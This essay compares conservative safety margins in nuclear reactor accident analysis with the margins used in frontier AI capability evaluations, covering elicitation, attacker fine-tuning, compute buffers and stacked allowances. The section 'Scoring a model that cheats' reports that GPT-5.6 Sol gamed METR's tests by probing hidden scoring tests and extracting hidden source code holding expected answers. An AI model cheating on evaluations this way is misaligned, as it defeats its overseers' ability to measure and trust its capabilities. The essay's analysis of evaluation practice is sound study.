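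Even for a single limit, an assumption may be pessimistic at one moment and optimistic later. SSG-2 gives the example of the drag between steam and water. If the analyst assumes little drag, the steam carries less water to the top of the core, and the cladding there gets hotter. But the steam also sweeps less water out of the system, so the model keeps more water than the real reactor would, and the emergency supply appears to refill the vessel too early.

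A further problem is that the worst values of different inputs may not be able to occur together. The IAEA revision notes that the highest decay heat and the most uneven distribution of power in the core cannot occur at the same point in the life of a batch of fuel. It says that analysts need not combine such conditions, but should include the worst physically possible combination. If they change related inputs independently, the model may violate basic physical laws such as the conservation of mass.

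Comparison with experiments would expose many of these errors, but it is difficult when the model is conservative. If the model predicts a much higher temperature than was measured, the gap might be intended pessimism, a mistake, or both. SSG-2 adds that results can depend on choices such as how finely the analyst divides the plant into sections, and warns that this effect can be especially large in a conservative analysis, whose results nobody can check against plant or experimental data.

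Both editions of the guide recommend realistic calculations as a check on conservative ones. The 2019 edition also calls for analysts to test how the result changes with the inputs, separately for each limit. It warns that changing one input at a time can mislead, because inputs that change together may offset or reinforce each other.

### Cases from UK nuclear sites

The Safety Case Forum guide contains cases in which excessive caution affected the plant itself. In one facility, designers installed four cooling coils in a tank for radioactive liquid that heats itself. The coils were enough for the hottest liquid, but the designers apparently gave little thought to too much cooling. When the facility started work, the liquid became too cold. The operators took two coils out of use, ran the other two at low flow, and wrote an instruction for bringing an idle coil back. Apparently nobody considered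 that an idle coil might leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would flow out past the shielding when the coil restarted. A later safety review found the problem, and the operator withdrew the instruction before any unusual dose occurred.

Another site overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out of the area while fuel was there. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock was working correctly, but the radiation was too weak to trip it or to really concern operators. The Forum complains that such events discredit safety analysis. The overestimate also lasted until someone compared it with the real fuel.

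A third case concerns the phrase "cannot rule out", or something very close to it. A store held packages of self-heating radioactive material, and a ventilation system kept them cool. Safety assessors asked specialists whether the packages could release radioactive material if the ventilation failed. After four weeks the specialists replied that they could not prove that a release was impossible, and the assessors went on as though one would happen. Weeks later they concluded that the store needed:

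- an additional fan with a separate electricity supply and a backup generator;
- strict instructions for operators and restrictions on fan maintenance;
- a new emergency procedure, which staff would have to practise every year.

Nobody went back to the specialists until then. They had spent little effort on the question, left out heat loss by conduction, and not considered in detail the temperature at which a release would begin. Their calculation also let the temperature rise until it levelled off, which assumed that nobody would restore the cooling. A more detailed calculation showed that no release could reasonably occur. The Forum blames poor communication as well as excessive caution, and thinks the original assumption would have been acceptable if the consequences had been small and the store had needed no changes.

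Excessive caution can also shift risk to other people or to a later time. Workers who inspect and repair additional safety equipment receive radiation doses, and delay can leave a hazard in place for longer. One operator thought it needed a robot to move packages out of a store because it had planned around the most radioactive package. But workers' average doses depend mainly on the average package, and a review of the whole range showed that people could move the packages safely by hand. The site improved its security significantly earlier than it would have with the robot.

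Large margins can also hide how safe a facility is. One UK operator's worst-case doses were about 200 times its "best-estimate" doses, so a worst-case dose of 20 mSv would correspond to a "best estimate" of only 0.1 mSv, and even the "best estimates" were cautious. The Forum recommends calculating a true best estimate for comparison.

A margin can run out unnoticed when people rely on it more than once. The Forum describes operators who answer a series of unexpected findings by pointing to the same conservatism each time, until the findings together have used it up and the safety argument has become optimistic. In its earlier example, the cautious dose is 60 mSv and the best estimate is 15. Suppose three discoveries each raise the best estimate by 60%. The fourfold margin easily covers any one of them, and an analyst could truthfully say so each time, but together they raise the best estimate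 to about 61 mSv, above the cautious figure.

These examples come from a forum of nuclear operators, who pay for unnecessary precautions. The Forum includes more examples of excessive than of insufficient caution, and says this is because excessive caution is more common in current safety cases. In most of the examples, the harm was wasted money, delay or loss of credibility. The tank example comes closest to showing that caution created a danger, and nobody was hurt.

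### Best estimate plus uncertainty, step by step

Best estimate plus uncertainty replaces the single pessimistic run with many realistic ones. Its usual form proceeds as follows:

1. The analyst chooses an accident and keeps some deliberate pessimism about the plant, such as the failure of an important safety system.
2. Experts rank the physical phenomena in that accident by importance. They need a new ranking for each type of accident, because a small break and a large one develop differently.
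3. The analyst gives each important uncertain input a probability distribution, using plant records and comparisons between the model and experiments. If data are too scarce, the analyst may fix the input at a pessimistic value.
4. A computer draws a random value for every uncertain input at once, and the model calculates the accident with those values. The process repeats many times.
5. The analyst uses the results to set an upper bound on the peak cladding temperature and compares the bound with 1,200°C.

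Regulators commonly want 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible results lie below the limit, a standard known as 95/95. According to SSG-2, they chose 95% mainly for consistency with ordinary engineering practice. Certainty is impossible because an analyst can run only a limited number of calculations.

One 95 is a share of the possible accidents, given the uncertain inputs, and the other is the analyst's confidence that they judged that share correctly from a limited number of runs.

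The minimum number of runs is 59. Suppose 95% of possible runs stay below a temperature T. Each random run then has a 0.95 chance of staying below T, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95 to the power 59, or about 0.048. The chance that at least one run is hotter than T, which makes the hottest run an upper bound on T, is therefore slightly more than 95%. With 58 runs, the chance that all stay below T is about 0.051, which just misses the standard.

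This argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of uncertain inputs. An analyst with fifty uncertain inputs needs no more runs than one with five. The bound also does not drift upwards as the list of inputs grows, whereas the compounding formula shows that a stack of conservative assumptions does.

More runs allow the analyst to discard the hottest results and still meet the standard:

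| Runs | Result used as the bound | Average share of possible results below the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Hottest | 98.3% |
| 93 | Second hottest | 97.9% |
| 124 | Third hottest | 97.6% |

The last column moves towards 95% as the number of runs increases. An analyst who does only 59 runs therefore gets a more cautious bound, on average, but uses less computing. Unlike the caution from stacked assumptions, this extra caution has a known size, and the analyst can reduce it by doing more runs.

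### Weak points in the 95/95 bound

Mendizábal and Pelayo support the method and say that it lets a regulator put a probability on the safety margin instead of stating that enough margin exists. They also list places where the result can go wrong.

The temperature of the hottest of 59 runs depends partly on chance. If temperatures in the invented plant follow a bell curve with a true 95th percentile of about 1,032°C, the hottest run would typically be about 1,080°C. About one time in twenty it would be below 1,032°C, so the bound would fail, and about one time in twenty it would be above 1,150°C. Two competent analysts using the same model of the same plant could therefore report figures a hundred degrees apart.

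An analyst can also retry a failed set of runs with new random numbers. Suppose exactly 95% of possible runs stay below the limit, so that the plant only just meets the standard. A set of 59 runs would then pass about one time in twenty, but the chance of at least one pass in five attempts, each with new random numbers, would be about 22%. Mendizábal and Pelayo want regulators to watch what they call the "reseeding policy", particularly when an operator modifies the plant or finds an error and has to repeat the analysis. Keeping the old random numbers prevents such retries, but it also carries over any luck in the original draw.

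Some runs crash before they finish. If crashes are more common in severe conditions, replacing each crashed run with a new random one removes some of the hottest cases. Mendizábal and Pelayo advise rerunning crashed cases with different numerical settings and reporting any remaining crashes to the model's developers. They consider replacement acceptable if the experts decide that the faults do not undermine the model. A stricter analyst could count a crash as a breach of the limit, but a single breach raises the minimum from 59 runs to 93.

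The probability distributions matter more than the number of runs, because 59 samples from the wrong distributions give a precise but misleading result. When data are limited, Mendizábal and Pelayo recommend biasing each distribution in the harmful direction. This brings back some stacking, though on a smaller scale. In the invented plant, increasing each of the four standard deviations from 40°C to 50°C raises the 95th percentile from 1,032°C to about 1,065°C, still far below the stacked figure of 1,163°C. A missing phenomenon is harder to deal with, because all 59 runs omit it and the confidence level does not reflect the omission. SSG-2 therefore requires enough data to show that the model includes every important phenomenon or allows for its effects.

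Some analysts avoid the 59-run minimum by fitting a bell curve to fewer results. The usual statistical test rejects the curve only if the data clearly contradict it, and a small sample seldom does. If the real distribution has a long tail of high temperatures, the bell curve understates the uncertainty. Mendizábal and Pelayo would instead accept the bell curve only on strong evidence that it fits.

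A plant must usually meet several limits at once, including limits on cladding oxidation and on hydrogen. An analyst needs 124 runs to bound three quantities separately and hold 95/95 for all three together. Mendizábal and Pelayo avoid this by recording only whether each run met every limit. If all 59 runs meet them all, the analyst can claim 95/95 for the limits jointly but gets no separate bound for each.

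The method is also awkward for setting a plant's operating limits, such as its maximum power. With a conservative method, a calculation at the edge of the permitted range is meant to cover every condition inside it. Random runs scatter across the range and may never come near its corners, so 59 good results do not show that the plant would be safe operating at one for months. Mendizábal and Pelayo suggest fixing the operating conditions at their permitted extremes and running another full set of calculations. This would return to worst-case inputs for the conditions that operators control.

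## The margins used in AI capability assessments

AI assessors have no counterpart to Appendix K, the US rule that gave reactor owners fixed pessimistic values to use. The European code calls for a safety margin but doesn't specify its size, so each developer sets its own and can change it when it rewrites its policy. Anthropic started in 2023 with several numerical margins based on compute and had dropped them all by 2026.

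### Weak elicitation

Besides adding an allowance for the elicitation gap, testers can shrink the gap by putting more effort into elicitation, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist in which its researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot study, repair gross failures, and try any prompting technique that might raise the score. They report both failed and successful attempts so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

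AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. That range is the full benefit of the techniques, and testers who already use good prompts and tools have captured part of it. How much of the rest an attacker could gain depends on their technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing power, so the same test score needs a larger margin for a government laboratory than for a novice.

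Barnett and Thiergart cite METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines in their list of the assumptions behind evaluations. Good elicitation also requires access. METR (2026) reports that when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 the company replaced this figure with a requirement to match the efforts it expected of attackers. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, evaluators had to assume that attackers might get around the model's safeguards or steal the model, so they tested versions without safety training. They also had to consider what a realistic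 attacker could add with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. An outsider could have checked the 1% rule easily, but it guaranteed nothing about the result. The later requirement is based on the right quantity, but evaluators have to guess how hard attackers will try.

Retests of the same model give some evidence on whether past allowances were large enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which models try to exploit buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws. After other researchers gave it better scaffolding, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. An assessor who had tripled the first score to be safe would have reported 15%. This case is extreme, since on many other benchmarks scores for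 the same model rise steadily without a jump.

In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team was blunter in a comment on the blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low even with better elicitation. A model close to its threshold would not have had that margin.

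Developers still make some allowance for elicitation in 2026, and the European code requires one, but Anthropic's policy no longer includes a figure for it. The company now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evidence.

### Fine-tuning by an attacker

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers did this fine-tuning themselves and measured the result, instead of adding an allowance for it to the test scores.

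Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the other danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and that a little more training would not change this.

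The comparison model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The fine-tuned model did not reach o3's level overall. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity it never beat o3, and the extra training improved its score on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the statistical uncertainty. On simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released gpt-oss-120b.

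The assessment ruled out High capability despite several conservative assumptions. The High level in biology concerns help to novices, but the simulated attacker had OpenAI's most effective training methods, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned, which exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers can already download. The researchers measured the combined effect of fine-tuning and better tools, so they did not need to assume a separate factor for each and multiply them.

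The gpt-oss study also lists reasons why its tests may have fallen short of the worst case. The training data were limited and covered the relevant skills unevenly, and the scaffolds were simple. An attacker might also give the model more pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, on the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. There is some evidence against this last concern, because o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that filter, did no better in biology. Using o3 as a yardstick is a further weakness. The study places gpt-oss below o3, which OpenAI had placed below the threshold, but does not give the remaining distance to the threshold, and any mistake about o3 carries over to gpt-oss.

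The results show why a single multiplier for fine-tuning would not work. On one biology test the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so no multiplier could have predicted the score of the fine-tuned version, which exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. In the cybersecurity tests, where the released model never refused, the right allowance for fine-tuning was close to zero. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing. A careful evaluator would already have done both as part of ordinary elicitation.

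None of several other methods for drawing out more cyber ability added more than four percentage points. This is evidence that an elicitation allowance can be too large. If a developer has already trained a model extensively to use tools, as OpenAI had, less ability may remain hidden than in GPT-4 Turbo. Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that later models might be easier to elicit, but called this prediction very uncertain. The evidence is limited to one model, and the gains may have been small because the researchers used simple scaffolds and didn't try better ones.

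Tests of this kind were not yet standard practice in 2026. In a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list pre-release testing of how open-weight models respond to deliberate harmful retraining as a current priority. They estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so attackers may be able to fine-tune a model with today's frontier abilities within about a year.

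A developer that keeps its weights private faces less risk, but somebody could still steal them or misuse its fine-tuning service. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic included "headroom" for both possibilities in the months after testing, and said these effects were very difficult to estimate. In Version 3.4, Anthropic mentions stolen or modified weights among the things a developer's safety argument should address, but gives no figure.

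### Compute and time buffers

A compute buffer works together with a testing schedule. The developer tests again after a set amount of growth in compute and requires each tested model to be below the threshold by more than that amount.

Anthropic measured growth in effective compute. A K-fold increase in effective compute means that a model's performance on the relevant tasks has improved as much as it would have with K times the training compute.

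| Anthropic policy | In force from | When to test or report again | Required distance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | September 2023 | 4× effective compute, or 3 months | 6× |
| Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | 4× effective compute, or 6 months of better post-training | "Sufficiently far", with informal forecasts |
| Version 3.4 | July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | No figure |

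Under the 2023 figures, a model exactly six times below the threshold could grow fourfold before its next test and still be 1.5 times below it. That remaining margin is small if it also has to cover late tests and weak elicitation, since AISI puts the full benefit of elicitation at a factor of five to twenty. The three-month interval was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, according to the 2023 wording reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

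Anthropic struggled to show that the buffer existed. In its 2024 review, it reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold distance. It had used observations and rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal while abilities rose smoothly with scale. The new version dropped the figure. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for it to predict confidently how large a buffer to require.

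Anthropic lengthened the time interval for a different reason. Testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods, so the cautious schedule was weakening elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time as a stopgap for tracking post-training progress because it had no metric for how much fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding had improved.

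One provision in Version 2.2 tied the margin to the evidence. If an assessment put a model barely below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as Version 3.0, which introduced the Risk Reports. Under Version 3.4, the company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. "Significantly" is a matter of judgement. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

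A calendar-based testing schedule becomes less cautious when progress speeds up. In a footnote about measuring progress, Anthropic gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing and threefold from better algorithms. At that rate it grows threefold in six months, which the old sixfold buffer would have covered. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, so a model could use up a sixfold buffer in less than five months. The old fourfold trigger would have required a new test in less than four months.

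Barnett and Thiergart point out that Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, also relied explicitly on a safety buffer, and that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did so implicitly. They object that a buffer of any size can fail, because the warning ability and the dangerous one may share a cause and appear together, and because better elicitation can raise both at once without any change in training. Their objection has some practical support, since Anthropic could not establish the sixfold distance for its own tests, but it does not justify having no buffer.

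### Early thresholds

Developers set early thresholds because a lesser ability is easier to measure or because they want time to prepare. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a reason to move to its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more tests and faster preparation, because it had come to believe that the abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3. It said it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. Anthropic thus judged its early threshold too cautious, though a developer always has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

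Under Version 2.2, the checkpoint was the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. A model that couldn't do this was below both of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research, the lower of which was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. A whole job requires much more than a day's task, so the checkpoint made it easy to rule out both thresholds by a wide margin.

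Frontier models soon used up that margin. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, which is inside the checkpoint's range, and the 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are all above it. Both are OpenAI models, and a time horizon doesn't measure whether a model can do a wide range of tasks reliably, but the figures show where the frontier was. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out the lower research threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.4 mentions only that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research "may be sensible".

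An early threshold and a compute buffer can be the same margin under two names. Anthropic's early evaluations used a "red line" and a "yellow line". A commentator on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* guessed that the red line was the real threshold and that the yellow line was at least six times lower in effective compute. If so, an outsider who counted the yellow line and the sixfold buffer as separate margins would have thought the assessment far more cautious than it was.

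### Statistical bounds and proxy tests

A model's score depends partly on which tasks the testers chose and on luck in each attempt. Assessors can account for this by reporting a range and comparing its upper end with the threshold. METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 75 to 350 minutes, with an upper end slightly more than twice the estimate. METR reported this range with its finding that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, so readers can check the finding against the upper end.

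The size of this margin depends on the data, and adding tasks usually narrows it. It does not account for weak elicitation, which lowers the whole range no matter how many tasks the testers add.

Assessors don't calculate the margin they add when they treat a proxy as equivalent to the real world. An assessor who sees a model break into 3 of 20 practice networks may assume that it would do as well against real ones. Wallace and colleagues describe their simulated networks as less complex than the systems of real companies, which makes the assumption conservative. They treat a poor result on such tests as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for High capability, but they don't take a good result as showing that it has reached that level.

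The assumption can also be too optimistic, since an attacker may have routes to the harm that the test leaves out. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. Evaluators can expect about 60% on further questions of the same kind, but they cannot assume the same rate on tasks that an attacker chooses.

The number of attempts also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching published code for flaws on a private computer could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not. Counting a puzzle as solved if any of 367 attempts succeeds is therefore realistic for the first attacker and very cautious for the second. Assessors still use both bounds and proxies in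 2026. The proxy step is the hardest of these margins to see because it is not expressed as a number.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about METR's hidden scoring tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard software.

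A small invented example shows the choice that the scorer faces. A model attempts 20 tasks. It solves 8 properly, cheats on 6 and fails 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the scorer discards the tasks on which it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. In the real test, the difference was much larger:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
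|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The middle estimate has such a wide interval because discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a model this capable. The way cheating is counted also affects how Sol compares with other models. If it counts as failure, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. If it counts as success, Sol's estimate is more than 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks.

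METR's standard rule is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether the model can do the work. It is not conservative for safety, because a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly gets no credit for it. Finding a way into hidden source code is also a skill that matters when assessing hacking. Counting every cheat as a success gives too much credit, since some of those tasks were probably beyond the model. The choice of rule would hardly matter for a checkpoint at 8 hours, because all three estimates are higher, but it would decide the outcome for a threshold at 40 hours, a working week.

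METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR reports that this changed none of its conclusions. METR's rule remains its standard in 2026. Publishing all three figures shows how much the choice among them matters.

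### Counting the same uncertainty twice

An assessment can account in several places for improvements in post-training, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that developers and users add to a finished model. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic considered these improvements four times. Six months' worth of them triggered a new assessment, and evaluators had to use the techniques a realistic attacker would have. The company also kept a margin in case someone modified a stolen or fine-tuned model in the following months, and it forecast how far elicitation would improve before the next round of tests.

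Two of these four margins overlap. The trigger only sets a date, and the evaluators' own elicitation covers techniques that exist on the day of the test, but the headroom and the forecast both concern techniques that appear after it. An assessor who added a separate allowance for each of those two would count much of the same improvement twice. It is unclear whether Anthropic did this, because its forecasts were informal and it published no figures for the headroom.

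AISI researchers think elicitation experiments may help forecast what later models will do. But an assessor who uses one experiment to estimate both the present elicitation gap and next year's growth derives two margins from a single result.

Suppose better post-training could be worth up to a threefold increase in effective compute, and the assessor includes this factor of 3 in each of the allowances for elicitation, attacker fine-tuning and growth before the next test. The total allowance is then 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If all three allowances cover the same improvement, the total should be 3. If they cover three separate, independent and equally uncertain improvements, the compounding formula gives about 6.7. The figure of 27 is right only if there are three separate improvements and all of them turn out large. An assessor therefore has to know what each allowance covers before combining them,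 and a shared cause alone does not justify deleting one.

| Uncertainty | Margins that can cover it | When it counts twice |
|---|---|---|
| Better post-training after the test | Elicitation allowance, attacker fine-tuning, time buffer | Each margin assumes the same new techniques |
| Refusals that hide ability | Testing without safety training, attacker fine-tuning | The test version already answers, and the assessor adds a fine-tuning gain that came mostly from ending refusals, as in the gpt-oss biology tests |
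| Growth before the next test | Compute buffer, early threshold | The threshold is already low to leave time for growth, and the model must also be a set distance below it |
| Ability hidden by cheating | Counting cheats as successes, elicitation allowance | The assessor credits the model with the tasks, then raises the score again for ability it did not show |
| Distance between the test and real harm | Treating proxy success as real ability, early threshold | An easy proxy stands in for a skill that is itself only a precursor of the harm |
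| Luck in the choice of tasks | Statistical upper bound | Not normally, since the other margins cover different errors |

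## Does the stack put every frontier model over the threshold?

A developer that multiplies enough margins may end up treating every new model as dangerous, whatever the model scored. The argument that this happens at the frontier has three premises:

1. Every margin raises the assessed capability above the test score.
2. The margins multiply when the assessor combines them.
3. Frontier models' scores are closer to the threshold than the combined factor.

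If all three premises hold, every new frontier model is over the threshold, and the threshold is saturated. This conclusion follows from the premises, so the important question is how often they are true.

### When the premises hold

A safety margin raises the assessed value almost by definition, but only if the developer applies it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviews test reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concludes that the companies underestimate their models' abilities. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.6 a score of 0.21, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on an AI research test, then about 0.72 after it allowed the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, and Anthropic says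 its scores are not directly comparable with METR's. Doubling Anthropic's 0.21 or Google DeepMind's 0.15 would still give a lower score than better testing found.

Margins can multiply freely on a scale with no upper limit, such as time horizon or effective compute, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. The model that broke into 3 of 20 practice networks has a success rate of 15%, which a tenfold margin would raise to 150%. If an assessor caps the result at 100%, every model that scores 10% or more gets the same assessment. Multiplying the odds (3 successes to 17 failures) by ten instead gives a success rate of 64%, which leaves room for better models to score higher. Many thresholds have no numerical scale, so there is nothing to multiply. Anthropic's biggest early decision, for example, depended on whether a model could "significantly assist" a novice.

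The distance between frontier models and a threshold varies by threshold and shrinks as models improve. An example with invented numbers shows how much this distance affects whether stacked conservative assumptions put every frontier model over the threshold.

### An invented example

A model has a measured time horizon of 5 hours and the threshold is 40 hours, a working week. The assessor makes three allowances, each with a central value (the median) and a pessimistic value (the 95th percentile).

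| Allowance | Central factor | Pessimistic factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 1.3 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning by an attacker | 1.3 | 2 |
| Growth before the next test | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 2.5 | 10 |

With the central factors, the assessed horizon is about 12.7 hours, less than a third of the threshold. With the pessimistic factors, it is 50 hours, and the assessor reports that the model may be over the threshold.

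The 50-hour estimate comes from stacking three 95th percentiles. If the factors are lognormal and independent, the compounding formula gives a 95th percentile of about 28 hours, which is under the 40-hour threshold, and the true value has about a 1 in 115 chance of exceeding 40 hours. If the three factors rise and fall in perfect step, 50 hours is the correct 95th percentile. The chance of exceeding 40 hours is then about 1 in 12, which is too high for an assessor who wants 95% confidence.

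The finding for this model depends on how strongly the uncertainties are correlated. If each pair of factors has a correlation of about 0.55 on the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile reaches the 40-hour threshold. Elicitation and fine-tuning are probably correlated, since both add less to a model that its developer has already trained heavily to use tools. Growth before the next test is less closely related to either. If elicitation and fine-tuning are perfectly correlated but growth is independent of them, the 95th percentile is about 34 hours, which is still under the threshold.

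If the elicitation and fine-tuning allowances count the same improvement twice, removing the repeat brings even the pessimistic result down to 25 hours.

### What the margins are worth in time

A margin also gives lead time. If the frontier time horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold margin equals 3.3 doublings, so the stack triggers stronger safeguards about 13 months before the test score reaches 40 hours.

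| What the assessor compares with 40 hours | Total factor | Score that triggers safeguards | Date, relative to the 5-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score alone | 1 | 40 hours | 12 months later |
| Central estimate | 2.5 | 15.8 hours | 7 months later |
| 95th percentile, independent factors | 5.6 | 7.1 hours | 2 months later |
| Stack | 10 | 4 hours | 1 month earlier |

Compounding accounts for only 3.3 of the 13 months. About 5.4 months come from correcting the raw score to the central estimate, which any careful assessor would do, and another 4.6 come from protecting against uncertainty at the 95th percentile. For a developer that releases a frontier model every two months, the 3.3 months from compounding put one or two extra models under strict safeguards.

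The lead time depends on the pace of progress. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the stack would trigger 23 months early, and compounding would account for about 6 of those months. If it doubled every three months, the stack would trigger 10 months early, and compounding would account for 2.5. An over-cautious stack therefore matters less when progress is faster. The example's growth allowance may be too small, because at a four-month doubling the expected growth between six-monthly tests is 2.8-fold, more than the "pessimistic" allowance of 2.5-fold.

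The stack therefore puts every frontier model over a threshold during the year or so before the frontier truly reaches it, but not over thresholds that are further away. Once the frontier has crossed a threshold, every new frontier model is over it even if the assessor adds no margin. A long run of models over a threshold can therefore come from either conservative margins or actual capability, and telling them apart takes evidence about how the developer reached each finding.

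### Claude Opus 4 and the first precautions

The main published decisions since 2025 include models on both sides of the line.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, help for novices with weapons | Could not rule out |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Same | Below |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI High, biology | Treated as High, as a precaution |
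| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI High, biology and cyber | Below |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI High, cyber | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Critical, cyber | Could not rule out |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Same | Reached |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1), novel weapons (CB-2), AI research | Over CB-1, below the others |
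| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic, CB-2 and AI research | Below both |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's expected future models | Anthropic, AI research | Reached |

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not determined that the model had reached the relevant threshold, CBRN-3, which is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But its policy at the time also required stronger safeguards for any model that it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). An unfinished assessment therefore led to the same safeguards as a crossed threshold.

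The decision rested partly on measured ability. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, including some about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed unlike any model they had tested. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company felt the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

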